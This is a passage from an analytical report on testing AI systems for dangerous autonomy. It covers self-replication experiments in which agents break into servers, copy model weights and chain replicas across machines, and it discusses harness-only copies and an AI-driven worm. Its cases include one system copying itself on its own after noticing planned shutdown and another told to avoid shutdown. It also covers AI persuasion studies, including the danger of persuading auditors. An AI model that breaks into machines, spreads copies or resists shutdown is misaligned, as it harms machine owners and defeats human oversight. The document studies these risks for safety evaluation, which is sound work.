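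These models' success seems odd, since public rankings placed them well below some of the OpenAI and DeepMind models that had failed so many replication tasks. The harness may explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues prompted each model to plan three steps ahead and to write down what it had learned and what was still missing, but the companies had published too little about their own harnesses to allow a comparison. The task also differed. Whether a test of the whole sequence is harder than a test of its parts depends on how hard the parts are. In the Fudan experiment, the target machine was available from the start, and both it and the original were containers (sealed-off software environments) on one physical server.

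Pan and colleagues also report successful runs in three harder scenarios. In one, the target machine lacked some of the necessary software and storage. In another, the researchers instructed a system to avoid being shut down. In the third, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. These runs show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

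### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, tested self-replication without giving the agent access to the target machine. They gave it one instruction, to break into the machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find a weakness in a web application, take control of the machine hosting it, transfer the weights and harness, and start the replica. They counted a run as a success only if the replica answered requests.

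The researchers tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and several open-weight Qwen models. The table shows how far the models got, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the target | Transferred the weights | Produced a working replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
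| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 56% | 33% |

OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working replica, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced one in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

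Each Claude figure comes from only 36 or 37 runs, but the rise from 6% to 81% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

The middle columns show that Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, so later models improved by getting better at moving a very large set of files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Developers want their products to do this kind of ordinary technical work well, so a company could raise its model's ability to replicate without training it to attack anything.

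The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, where the agents could not reach them, so these agents installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of copying themselves. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the model it installed was weaker and completed the same task in 19% of its own attempts. A chain of replication starting with Opus 4.6 would therefore lose much of its ability after one generation. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

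Air and colleagues also tested whether a replica could go on to copy itself. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on the first. It broke into the second machine, copied itself there and gave the copy its original instructions. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness. Nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the chain, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

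This demonstration does not establish a success rate. If each copy had one attempt and a one-in-three chance, a chain of three would succeed once in 27 tries. When the larger Qwen3.5 attacked successive targets in a separate series, its success rate was 19% at the first, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. But a population of copies that can retry every hour could still grow if people were slow to remove them. Nobody tried to stop the copies in the experiment, so it did not measure removal.

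Other parts of the design made the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues built the targets themselves, each with one simple weakness and none of the protective layers companies normally use. They gave the agent the target's address and made sure the machine had the processors and storage to run the model. They think the main obstacle to replication on the real internet is probably finding machines that are powerful, reachable and poorly protected, which they did not test.

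The results could also be too low. The researchers did not tune the harness to any of the open-weight models or train any model for the task. When an agent failed at the copying stage, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Better software around the same weights might fix either problem.

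The agents were also told to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the propensity to do so, and they measured only ability. They mention a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models, given access to a system for managing servers, tried to replicate under operational pressure without being told to. The distinction between ability and propensity hardly matters if a person wants to release a self-copying agent, since that person would supply the instruction.

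### Whether anyone would notice

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in the Palisade study, thought it was probably the first demonstration of a model breaking into a new server and copying itself there. But he compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring (remarks to the *Guardian*, repeated in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

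O'Reilly's most specific objection is that an agent would be extremely conspicuous if it sent 100 gigabytes across a company's network each time it took over a machine. His figure is reasonable, because the larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes.

Air and colleagues accept that defenders could see the transfers and unusual processor activity, but argue that machine-learning companies move files of this size all the time. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took with the median of 10 days that organisations take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. That comparison probably overstates the agents' chance of escaping detection. The median covers all sorts of intruders, many of whom try to avoid notice, and an agent moving 119 gigabytes an hour would likely attract attention sooner. The machines that can run such a model are also expensive,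 which gives their owners a reason to watch them.

O'Reilly added that malicious software has copied itself between machines for decades. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School made a similar point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, calling the Palisade agent "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. The description is accurate, but the planner makes a practical difference. A conventional worm has a fixed set of methods, so defenders can stop it by fixing the weaknesses it uses. The Qwen agent met a different weakness on each machine and had to work out for itself how to get in. How well it would do against weaknesses nobody had planted is still unknown.

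Smaller models weaken the objection about traffic. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 9 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer in his home. Its file was 768 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the larger Qwen model. Saxton told it which three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

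Saxton's anecdote about an evening at home illustrates the trade-off. A small model is easier to move and can run on more machines, but it makes more mistakes. O'Reilly's objection therefore holds for today's most capable models but weakens as small models improve.

### Small models on household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, examines how soon small models might be good enough to do this. Zhou and Freeman looked at cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which often have poor security and are hardly monitored by anyone.

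In one experiment, the researchers linked 15 TV boxes, priced at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. According to Saxton's account of the study, the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, which a person could read in a few hours. An agent that had to think through many steps at this speed might need days to copy itself once. Zhou and Freeman also expect a population of such agents to take days to double.

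Another experiment tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar equipment. The model, which had 9 billion parameters, got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps of replication, but make mistakes when they have to do the steps in sequence.

The researchers tested the complete sequence on eight Android devices, emulated in software, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model in the study finished the whole test. The researchers had left the devices without a login check. Saxton notes that they describe the result as an upper bound and say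 that no full rogue replicator exists yet.

GLM-5.2 may not have copied itself either. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article that accuses Anthropic of building a case against Chinese open-weight models, reports that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. This is plausible because a TV box could not hold a model the size of GLM-5.2. If the report is right, the test has the same gap as Palisade's tests of commercial models, in which a capable model installed a less capable one.

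Zhou and Freeman try to bridge this gap with a forecast. They predict that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's present ability on the simplified test by the end of 2026, and that small models that spread with their own weights may be possible soon after. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, separates these two steps but overstates the first, saying that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. A small model that finishes the simplified test in December 2026 would confirm the original forecast for that date, even if no such model could yet spread among real devices with working logins.

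Palisade's results make the forecast more credible. Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters never produced a replica in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 succeeded in a third of its runs. Zhou and Freeman found that models of this size cannot yet complete the sequence, but Palisade's conditions were easier. Its targets were powerful servers with plenty of storage, and its harness divided the work between two agents so that neither ran out of context. A model on a TV box would have far less computing power and would have to adapt to less familiar equipment.

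Devices are plentiful. In 2025 Cybernews reported on Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million Android devices controlled by ordinary malware. If one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 boxes, a network of that size could hold at most 120,000 copies, each producing less than half a token a second. Connections between boxes in different homes would also be slower than those on a single laboratory network. Such a population could be extremely hard to eradicate because it would have no central point to switch off, but it would run so slowly that it is difficult to see how it could transform the Earth.

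Zhou and Freeman call this possibility a "digital slime mold" but do not claim that replication must take this form. They also mention a model with strong hacking skills that quickly breaks into data centres, and one that cheats people out of credit for computing time. Either could give each copy far more computing power than a TV box can.

### Copying the harness without the weights

A system can also spread without moving any weights. Its harness, instructions and stored memory may be only a few small files, and a copy of them on a new machine can use the internet to call a model running elsewhere. *personality self replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is about agents of this kind. In the comments, its author expects early ones to call a leading commercial model and later ones to run their own open models as these improve.

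Harness-only replication avoids two of the obstacles in the Palisade study. The new machine needs no special processor, and there is no 100-gigabyte transfer for anyone to notice. Each copy would also have the full ability of a leading commercial model, whereas the replicas Opus 4.6 set up had only Qwen's ability.

When an agent copies only its harness, every copy depends on the company that runs the model. The agent needs somebody else's access or a paid account, which requires money and an identity. If the company recognises the copies, it can cut off all those on an account at once. Because of this dependence, Pan and colleagues did not count a copied harness as replication. Their definition suits testing whether a system could survive against its developer's wishes, but it misses agents that multiply until the company notices them.

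The research group CleverHans built an AI-driven worm and let it spread through a test network of servers, workstations and household devices. Machines too weak to run a model sent their queries to more powerful machines that the worm had already taken over. Only some of the infected machines therefore had to be powerful, whereas every target in the Palisade experiment had to be. Defenders against such a worm would have no company to ask to intervene, but they could start by removing the powerful machines, which would leave the weaker ones without a model to query.

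### A review that predates the newest experiments

The 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative". It gives most of the other properties it covers, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, the higher rating of "weakly plausible".

The rating is based on only two studies of replication. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. After settling disagreements by majority vote, they rated one study as weak evidence that models can replicate and the other as weak evidence that they cannot, so the reviewers drew no conclusion.

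The review covers models released up to the middle of 2025. Claude Opus 4, which had a 6% success rate in the Palisade experiment, came out at the end of that period, and Opus 4.6 followed nine months later. The newer work also answers some of the reviewers' concerns about coverage, because it tests whether agents can break into machines and continue the chain of replication, and because one experiment used separately hosted machines on three continents. It does much less to address their concern about real-world conditions, because nobody defended the targets in Palisade's or Anthropic's tests. Future tests could add defenders without using the open internet by having security staff work against an agent on an isolated network. This would give a first measurement of how quickly people remove copies as well as how quickly an agent makes them. When AISI published RepliBench, it named testing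 the whole sequence in realistic security environments as a goal, and warned that the complexity of real systems would make such tests hard to build.

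## Tests of research ability and of influence over people

A system that cannot copy itself might still become prepotent by doing better research than humanity can, or by persuading people to hand over control. Replication tests don't cover these routes, which are harder to test because there is no list of steps that testers could set as tasks. Testers instead compare AI systems with skilled people on samples of the work far smaller than anything prepotence would involve.

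Most tests of research ability concern AI research, partly because a computer can run and check the work. A system that is good at AI research could also help build a more capable successor, which is one of the ways Critch and Krueger think technological autonomy could lead to prepotence.

### Timed tasks

The simplest tests give an agent a program or model to improve and a few hours to do it. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading models on 36 such tasks, three times per task, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task started from a working but deliberately poor version. An automatic checker scored the agent's final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

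Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on average scores, but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best run of three. A laboratory that can make many attempts and tell which one worked best would therefore get better results from a weaker model than its average score suggests.

The agents were much better at making things work than at finding new methods. Li and colleagues examined the best solution for each pairing of model and task and found only three novel approaches among the 252. They used language models as judges, so the exact count is uncertain. They conclude that current agents work more like engineers tuning a system than like independent researchers.

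Timed tasks also become obsolete quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark called CORE-Bench, which requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Once that happens, a test can no longer show whether models are still improving or how far they have surpassed the people who set the tasks.

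### Whole research projects

A timed task has a known goal and a score to raise, but researchers also have to decide what would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this part of the work with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

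Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed from the data it started with. For each paper's research question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the open internet.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The graders found their first ideas reasonable, but the agents discarded those ideas after small, weak tests. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent most of the remaining time documenting negative results. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents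 added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

A poor harness could have caused some of this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness. The new agent made better use of real-world data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again failed to make a novel contribution.

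Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The rejections are good evidence about these agents in mid-2026, but like any failed test, they don't set an upper limit on what the agents can do.

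Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve of its collaborators. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%, and most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen. These specialists had full details of the harness, though not the research questions, and still misjudged what the agents could do, which is a reason not to rely on developers' intuition about prepotence.

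Agents can also produce research in bulk. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system that chose its own topics within AI, ran the experiments and wrote 166 papers. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of them. Tang and colleagues report some strong papers, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems. Two of the named reviewers were also authors of the study, so the reviews were not fully independent. If even a few papers in a hundred are good, the value of such a system depends on how easily someone can find them.

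Acceptance of an AI-written paper by a conference would not be conclusive evidence of research ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those that were accepted.

### How much of a laboratory's work AI does

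Tests outside the laboratories cannot show how much AI is speeding up the work inside them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much its Claude models contribute to its AI research and development, measured by the share of the work they perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

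According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

Claude agents made the measurement in three stages, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*. One agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities, a second investigated how staff had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution. Errors could enter at each stage. For instance, work that staff discussed in person might leave no record, and the rating agent might overvalue the work of systems like itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%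 of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact share depends on unverified ratings.

A share of the work is also different from an increase in speed. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

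1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the 26% of the work that Claude led had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with most of the other work, so the real gain could be larger, but the slowest remaining human step would still limit it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become that step at Anthropic.

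Direct estimates of the increase in speed are modest. In a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess that AI had sped up the labour of Anthropic's staff by a factor of about 1.55. Its author thought that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

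Later figures from Anthropic, published in October 2026, show the same limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' working hours overtook human working hours at the company in March. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But these agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Hours measure activity rather than useful results, so the sixfold figure is weak evidence of progress.

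OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it. This is compatible with the results of Kirgis and colleagues because they gave their agents questions that were not well defined. OpenAI's claim rests on its own measurements, and what the company discloses can vary between documents. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, which had saved researchers several weeks, but left this out of the model's 81-page system card.

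### From one laboratory to all of human science

The tests described above set a much lower bar than Critch and Krueger's standard of outdoing the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. They compare a system with one expert's solution, one research team's paper or one company's staff. An index of 100% at AL5 would mean that Anthropic's models could do Anthropic's research without its researchers. It would not measure how the models compare with other laboratories or the rest of science.

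The tests also leave out most of the physical world. FARS accepted only proposals it could test by computer, within a fixed budget and without human labelling. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and an engineer building a factory needs land, machines and suppliers. A system far ahead of people in software might still depend on them for electricity and new processors, and people could use this dependence to stop it.

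How reassuring this is depends on how the system gets its physical work done. It might design robots to replace human workers, a long project that would give people many chances to intervene. Or it might pay people, who already build factories for clients they never meet. Evaluators could test the first possibility by giving an AI system control of an automated laboratory and a fixed budget, then comparing its results with those of several expert teams over months. This would still measure only one field at a small scale.

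AI systems could still advance faster than these comparisons suggest if each generation of models helped to build a better one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes such research as a potential source of major strategic surprise, although the participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were. A laboratory could therefore see moderate scores on every current test and have little time before those scores became high.

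### The AISI and Oxford persuasion experiments

Tests of influence have better human comparisons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. The team came mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford.

In the first three experiments, participants in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics themselves, and had about eight paid hours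 to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect was above the AI average.

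The AI systems' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human speed and message length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

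The 2023 paper *Artificial Influence* lists other reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive than people: an AI system can draft many replies and pick the best, never gets tired and has no reputation to protect. An AI system may therefore have advantages that a 14-minute conversation with a stranger does not reveal.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

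Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. By then, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Why moving individuals differs from moving nations

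Winning a donation of 21 pence is much easier than getting nations to give up control of their resources, partly because people guard large things more carefully than small ones. A system would also have to get the attention of a minister or a general before it could persuade either of them, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold long conversations. They note that outside such a survey, a persuader's reach may matter more than its skill.

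Participants also heard from only one persuader. In politics, opponents usually argue the other side, and they can use AI too. If two equally persuasive systems argue opposite sides to a voter, their effects may largely cancel out, and power might then go to whoever controls the systems.

An AI's chance of persuading an institution depends heavily on the institution's rules about who must agree. In the AISI and Oxford experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. Suppose a committee has five officials who all oppose a proposal, and each has an independent 48% chance of being won over, which is a generous assumption for the AI. The AI would then have about a 46% chance of winning a majority, but only a 2.5% chance of winning all five.

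Some of these differences could instead make the tests understate a system's influence. A single conversation leaves out the effect of talking to the same system every day for years, and a stranger lacks the trust that a long-standing adviser builds up. The experiments also excluded threats and bribes, which a system could use alongside argument. And a system may not need to persuade a whole nation directly. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system could persuade the people responsible for auditing it, who might be few.

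A test of an AI's power to influence nations would need many people with different roles and interests, rules for making binding decisions, and opponents with AI systems of their own. It would have to run for weeks or months and measure whether the institution gave up control of something it valued. Afterwards, the testers would ask the players to agree to take back control, and record whether the AI could prevent an agreement. This last step comes closest to Critch's description of a system that breaks up every agreement to stop it. Former officials could play the roles in an exercise like RAND's, but they would know that the resources were imaginary. A realistic version would mean manipulating a real government, so the strongest form of the test is infeasible for the same reason as a direct test of prepotence.

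### Scores that could signal danger

Neither kind of test has a score that would show an AI system is approaching prepotence. Even outperforming the best human experts can be weak evidence of it. AI systems have outperformed them at persuasion in text conversations, but nations have not handed over their resources to these systems. In research, the systems tested by Kirgis and colleagues remained well below the best experts, and surpassing those experts would still leave them far from outperforming all scientists together.

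The slowdown in a laboratory's progress when people leave the process would be a more useful warning sign than a skill score, because it would measure dependence on humans, which is more closely related to prepotence. If Anthropic's researchers stopped answering their agents for a month and the work continued at nearly the same pace, people would have lost one of their means of control. Agents that now spend 80% of their sessions waiting for a response are far from working this independently. The experiment would cover only software work at one company.

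### Moderate abilities in combination

Testing each route separately could also miss a system that is moderately good at several of them. For example, a system as persuasive as those in the AISI and Oxford experiments might talk a person into passing the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. A system with some research ability might find a way to shrink its own weights, making them easier to move unnoticed.

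Suppose testers score replication, research and influence from 0 to 1 and raise an alarm when any score passes 0.8, but a system becomes dangerous when its three scores add up to more than 2. A system scoring 0.7 on each has a total of 2.1, so it is dangerous but sets off no alarm. A system scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 sets off an alarm even though its total is only 1.3.

Nobody knows whether adding the scores is right. Adding suits cases where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, a system that fails an identity check might persuade someone to let it through. Multiplying is more appropriate if a plan needs every ability at once, because one weak ability can make the whole plan fail. Huang and colleagues multiplied their component scores, but that does not show how abilities combine outside simulations.

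To study how a system's abilities combine, testers could give it one goal, such as keeping a copy running for a month on an isolated network with human players, and vary whether it can send messages to people, run its own experiments to improve its software, or move its files to new machines. Turning each ability on or off gives eight versions to compare. If the system did much better with two abilities than their separate gains would predict, tests of each ability alone would be understating the danger.

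A model's combined abilities could also amount to less than separate tests suggest, and there is some evidence of this for models of mid-2026. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could do the separate engineering tasks, but they forgot instructions, misjudged their budgets and persisted with failing approaches. These weaknesses would have more chances to ruin a long campaign that combined replication, research and persuasion.

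The abilities can be spread across several models. One company's model might be persuasive and another's good at research, and a harness could call both. Under Critch and Krueger's definition, the two models together count as an AI system even if their makers never cooperated. Neither company would find the combined ability by testing only its own model.

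## Experiments on how far test scores fall short of real ability

A model's score depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow, as well as on the model itself. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as an observation of one model on one version of a test, under a particular procedure, computing budget and judge. The same model can score differently when the test version, procedure, budget or judge changes, so an elicitation gap can arise without any deception by the model or its developer.

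### Improvements made after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to quantify the gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results on "post-training enhancements", such as better prompts, access to tools, harnesses that split up a task, and methods for choosing the best of many answers.

Five extra points on a maths test and five on a general-knowledge test are hard to compare, so researchers converted each improvement into the amount of extra training that would have produced it. If an enhanced model trained with computation C matches the score of an unenhanced model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on several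 benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, and having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions had a gain above 26 on a maths benchmark. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite a cost of $50 million for the computation behind GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model, although choosing the best of 100 solutions also made the model 200 times as expensive to run.

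Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 26 on a maths benchmark doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with 26 times the computation. Developers have since built some of these techniques into their products, so today's scores already include some of the ability that tests missed in 2023. The concern remains, though, because a test before release cannot include techniques that people invent afterward. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin below the level of ability considered dangerous.

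### One model in two harnesses

A more recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026: 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The harnesses differed in what the model could keep from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

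Extra computation does not explain the difference. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

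The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

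The Provider Adapter is the better guide to what Astra could do in the real world, because anyone who deployed the model could use its memory features. A tester with only the Standard harness would have underestimated the score by 37 points. A gap this large may be specific to these games, which have fixed rules and depend heavily on remembering what the player has already learned.

### The computation allowed per attempt

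Testers normally stop an attempt after a set number of tokens, to keep costs down and results comparable. This used to make little difference, because models that had not succeeded early tended to get stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

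Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. If a model gains five points per doubling, a twentyfold increase in its budget (a little over four doublings) would add about 22 points, and gaining another 22 would take a further twentyfold increase. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost only about $10, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each.

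Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. An earlier AISI report said the longest task in this suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

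A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the relationship holds for longer tasks, a campaign lasting weeks would need far more than the 50 to 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in its largest tests.

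AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An operator does not need special skill to get these gains.

Extra computation helps much less on some other kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models at AISI with far more computation than evaluators normally allow.

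| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
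| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

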